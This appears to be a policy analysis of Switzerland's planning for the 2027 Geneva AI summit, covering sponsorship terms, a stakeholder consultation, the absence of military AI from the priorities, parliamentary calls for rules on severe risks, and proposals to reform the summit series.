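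The ministries gave five reasons for hosting the summit: to display Swiss AI research, mediate between rival powers, encourage Swiss firms to use AI, strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations, and promote AI in the service of international law. They worried that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and that Gulf states were competing to host the same organisations. In their discussion of international law, they cited Geneva's history as the centre of humanitarian law, but covered unequal access to computing power, discrimination and the misuse of personal data, and did not mention armies or weapons.

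Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, explained the theme at a forum in Bern in September 2026. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel 2027* (2026) reported that he assigned "innovation" mainly to Swiss business and research, and "trust" to the state, which would contribute to international cooperation on regulation. He said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. In July he had asked for international rules, but within as lean a framework as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

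### What sponsors may buy

The August announcement promised that sponsors' money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The ministries needed outside money because the Federal Council had refused to add to the federal budget. By around the end of 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society bodies had pledged 2.5 million francs.

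The released papers include an earlier offer to sponsors. A "Gold" partner paying at least 250,000 francs would receive a place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions and two seats at a dinner for senior guests. A "Light" partner paying 5,000 francs would receive one admission. Admission was otherwise by invitation only.

The offer is compatible with a strict reading of the August rule, because a seat on a panel does not give a company control of the agenda or a vote on a declaration. But it lets a company pay for a chance to address ministers, which few campaign groups could afford. The government may have changed the offer since, and its promise would be easier to check if it published the current terms.

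### The first consultation and the second

The Swiss government asked for ideas twice before August 2026. In October 2025 it invited federal offices and anyone on the Plateforme Tripartite, an open Swiss forum on digital policy, to suggest themes by the end of November. It received more than 80 replies. The ministries decided it was too early to fix the programme, because AI was changing quickly and they wanted to see what happened at the New Delhi summit.

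More is known about the second round, in spring 2026. GenAI Zürich, which runs a conference on generative AI, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and peace, prepared *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) for a meeting of the Plateforme Tripartite on 13 April. The report draws on a roundtable and written submissions.

The roundtable took place on 1 April with 42 invited participants. Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of ICT4Peace, moderated it with Ambassadors Thomas Schneider, deputy head of the communications office, and Markus Reubi, who leads the summit project at the foreign ministry. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) adds that the Swiss government had asked for the event. The organisers also received 55 written submissions, 52 of which gave substantive answers.

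The questions came from Schneider. In brief, they were:

1. Which Swiss strengths should the summit build on?
2. Where does the world most need dialogue and solutions, and what results do people expect from Geneva?
3. Who would support a particular outcome, and who would oppose it?
4. What practical tools could Swiss researchers and companies present?
5. How can the preparations include many kinds of people and still produce a coherent result?

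None of these questions mentions security, weapons or humanitarian law, so participants raised those subjects unprompted. Many also praised Swiss institutions and proposed Swiss products, but the first and fourth questions invited them to do so.

### Who answered

The report's appendices name the participants. Universities and technology firms dominated the roundtable. Six people came from ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, and others from Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and Swisscom. Besides Schneider and Reubi, the only public official listed was from the city of Geneva. Employees of companies such as IBM, SAP, Google, Roche and Zurich Insurance sent written submissions, as did many founders and consultants, several academics, a journalist and at least one student. Neither list shows anyone affiliated with a trade union, the Red Cross or the armed forces.

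The organisers write that the consultation was not "a statistically representative survey". The roundtable was by invitation, and the online form attracted people who had heard of it and wanted to be involved. Fifty of the form's respondents asked to contribute to the preparations. Most participants worked in Switzerland, although the summit is global.

The two groups also overlapped, with at least nine people on both lists, including the representatives of Amazon and Nvidia. Some of the agreement between the roundtable and the submissions therefore comes from the same people giving their views twice, though the organisers often treat it as a sign of broad support.

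### What they asked for

Participants were tired of declarations. They wanted Geneva to produce things that governments and small firms could use, such as audit templates, training materials and regulatory sandboxes. They also wanted a way to check what happened after the summit. Many wanted people from developing countries to help design the summit, and some proposed paying those from poorer countries and speeding up their visas.

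According to the executive summary, two subjects "stood out most clearly". One was trusted and sovereign infrastructure, meaning open models, transparency and less dependence on a few dominant suppliers. Respondents often cited Apertus, an open Swiss language model, as a possible contribution. Some complained that Switzerland lacked certified computing capacity for sensitive work, such as work with hospital data.

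The other subject was AI's effect on security, humanitarian law and human rights, "especially military use", autonomous systems and surveillance. The organisers recommended that Switzerland consider a separate workstream on human agency, humanitarian law and high-risk uses. This workstream would cover an army's cyber-attack on a hospital, which was outside Bletchley's scope.

The report is inconsistent about how prominent military use was in the consultation. Later in the report, the organisers write that participants "most consistently emphasised implementation, literacy, infrastructure and human rights-related concerns", without mentioning military use. The authors' interests may also have affected the summary. ICT4Peace has worked on conflict and technology for years, and one recommendation cites its own toolkit as an example. The finding could still be true, but outsiders cannot check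 how many people raised the subject because participants are anonymous under the Chatham House Rule.

### From the consultation to the August priorities

| Request in the spring | In the August announcement? |
|---|---|
| Trusted, open infrastructure | Not named; would fit either priority |
| Human rights and humanitarian law | Not named; could come under "responsible" use |
| Military use and autonomous systems | Not named |
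| AI literacy and help for small firms | Not named; would fit "prosperity and progress for all" |
| Practical results that last | Yes, in general terms: "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect |

The priorities do not mention military use, but they mention hardly any specific subjects, so the omission is weak evidence that the government rejected the topic. The communications office says the framework is meant to stay open to new developments. A session on targeting software could still take place under the heading of responsible use.

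The comparison also doesn't rule out that the consultation had an effect, since officials may have used the submissions to plan sessions they have yet to announce. But the consultation had little influence on the government's choice of "innovation" and "trust", because both words were already in the ministries' paper nine months before the roundtable. Participants could more easily influence what the summit does about trust than whether trust should be its subject.

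In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Schneider gave a likely reason for avoiding military AI. He said Switzerland would concentrate on topics with a chance of "the broadest possible consensus", because a small country cannot impose solutions. That approach tends to leave out the subjects on which people most need an agreement. Military AI is a poor candidate for consensus, as both the United States and China had declined to endorse the A Coruña text in February. Roundtable participants also noted that progress on military questions depends on whether major powers will engage.

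### The defence ministry

Switzerland's defence ministry has no publicly named role in the summit. It is not among the three ministries in the August announcement, though it could be one of the "other federal agencies". It had a chance to comment on whether and how to host. UVEK and EDA record that they consulted the general secretariats of all ministries on the second paper, and the formal procedure let every other ministry respond before the Federal Council decided. The section for other ministries' opinions is blank in the June 2025 draft, so there is no sign of whether the defence ministry replied or what it thought.

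If the summit takes up military use after all, the communications office's role would be a weakness. Its officials know the civilian debate well, but they do not buy or operate weapons, and governments at the REAIM workshops had complained that such talks left out the defence sector.

### The road to Geneva

The government labels events held before the summit "Road to Geneva". The communications office describes them as thematic meetings and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Business has been prominent in them so far.

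Rösti gave his September speech at one such event, run by the business association digitalswitzerland. The association is an official partner of the summit and plans a large side event and a Swiss AI Action Plan, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

Later that month, the Trust Valley Days in Lausanne brought together companies, start-ups, researchers and investors to discuss the sovereignty, security and governance of AI. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) quotes Delphine Bachmann, Geneva's economy minister, as saying the task was not "to be afraid of AI" but to give it effective and credible governance. Isabelle Moret, her counterpart from the canton of Vaud, stressed the economic side of trust and security. The organisers also presented 30 start-ups, some of which sell protection for AI agents or against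 data leaks. "Security" here mostly meant protecting systems from attack, and was treated both as a matter of policy and as something to sell. The organisers will meet again on 7 October 2027 to follow up on promises made in Geneva by governments and others.

Other groups have paid more attention to severe risks. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* mentions a conference at ETH Zurich on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The foundation contributed papers to the conference on extreme AI risks and on sovereign AI.

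In July, Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, Swissinfo reported from the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva (*Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The draft budget from December 2025 set aside 14,000 francs for engaging Swiss stakeholders, 85,000 for about five working groups, and 375,000 for lunches and coffee. The small sums for consultation do not prove a lack of interest, since consultation costs little when partners organise it and participants pay their own way. However, this arrangement favours groups that can afford to run an event.

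### Parliament asks for severe risks

In early October, members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, demanded that the summit's focus shift to global AI risks, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Around the same time, thirty members of the two houses founded a parliamentary group on AI, as Schröder reported in *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

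On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern. Twelve days later, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) reported that the government was recommending what appears to be a separate motion, backed by all groups, which asks for more ambition and money for the summit. The government seems more willing to promise ambition than to commit to rules in advance.

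Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, wants an international agreement on extreme risks from AI, like the agreements for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely examine their own models. He proposes that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity do for AI what the country's Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological agents.

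Andrey would change the theme to "Innovation through Trust". Rösti's "bridging" treated innovation and trust as separate things, which he had divided between business and the state. Andrey thinks hospitals, power grids and public offices will adopt AI only if somebody independent has tested it, so trust must come first and depends on evidence. This is close to what governments at Bletchley meant by safety, but in language that governments can accept at a summit about innovation.

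### Few members or many

The Swiss argument is part of an older one about the purpose of the summit series. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued for a forum mainly about advanced AI in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain. The forum would include companies and civil society and align its agenda with the safety institutes. In a longer proposal, she and colleagues from Oxford and elsewhere divide the summits into two tracks.

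| | Velasco (GovAI) | Velasco and colleagues (Oxford-led) | Geneva, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly advanced AI | Track 1: advanced AI; Track 2: AI in the public interest | Prosperity, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use |
| Who takes part | Governments, companies and civil society | Track 1: a core group and leading developers; Track 2: a wider group | Governments, international organisations, researchers, business and civil society |
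| Who sets the agenda | A framework for three to five years | A committee for Track 1; the host for Track 2 | The Swiss government |
| Continuity | Working groups that carry over between summits | A small lasting staff, and three successive hosts working together | An informal link between successive hosts |

Velasco argues that ministers and chief executives cannot attend every AI meeting, so they will skip one that resembles the others. Those who do come cannot work seriously on five subjects in two days. A changing agenda also prevents hosts from building on each other's results, which is hardest on hosts with little money. It also leaves a growing number of promises that nobody tracks.

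She concedes that breadth gives neglected issues more attention and helps people see how they are connected. Her argument is out of date in one respect, because the British and American institutes now have security or trade mandates, and a summit that followed their agenda closely would adopt those priorities. Velasco and colleagues add that relying on the institutes' network could alienate China, which is not a member.

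The two-track proposal is meant to keep the focus without excluding most of the world. Suggested criteria for Track 1 include a country's AI capabilities, its experts, its regulation and whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers. The provisional list of 15 countries and the EU includes the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Political declarations would come mainly from this track. Leading companies would join as members or, if governments wanted to keep membership to themselves, as observers.

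Governments outside Track 1 could object that they would have to live with decisions they could not influence. The authors reply that a small group can reach agreement more easily, and that poorer countries already take part in broader institutions. The first point is fair, but neither helps a government whose hospitals depend on a model that only Track 1 may discuss. The authors also admit that separating advanced AI from other AI could be artificial.

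Switzerland is not on the list. Under the proposal, only Track 1 members could bid to host, after a vote among themselves, so Geneva would have been ineligible unless the core group had first admitted Switzerland. The same paper also recommends neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that could exclude a neutral venue like Geneva.

The paper proposes a secretariat with a small team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside staff chosen by the host. With no permanent staff, each host starts almost from scratch. A fully independent secretariat would cost more and reduce the host's freedom, which is part of what persuades presidents and prime ministers to invest effort in a summit. Governments would still need to pay for the proposed team and give up some control, and the paper considers this political will more important than any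 particular design.

A broad summit has become harder to justify in Geneva, where the UN's Global Dialogue already offers every member state a broad discussion of civilian AI, though its defenders can point to the number of governments that endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider listed many other existing forums and promised to "do our best to bring them all together", building on all four earlier summits. This could help small delegations navigate them, but it gives a busy minister little reason to choose this meeting over the others.

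Some of the proposed reforms could go ahead without agreement on who belongs to the core group. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said his country looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The two countries could set up a working group on independent testing of advanced models, open to any government willing to contribute staff, and let it continue after Geneva. That would meet part of Andrey's demand and give the UAE existing work to build on.
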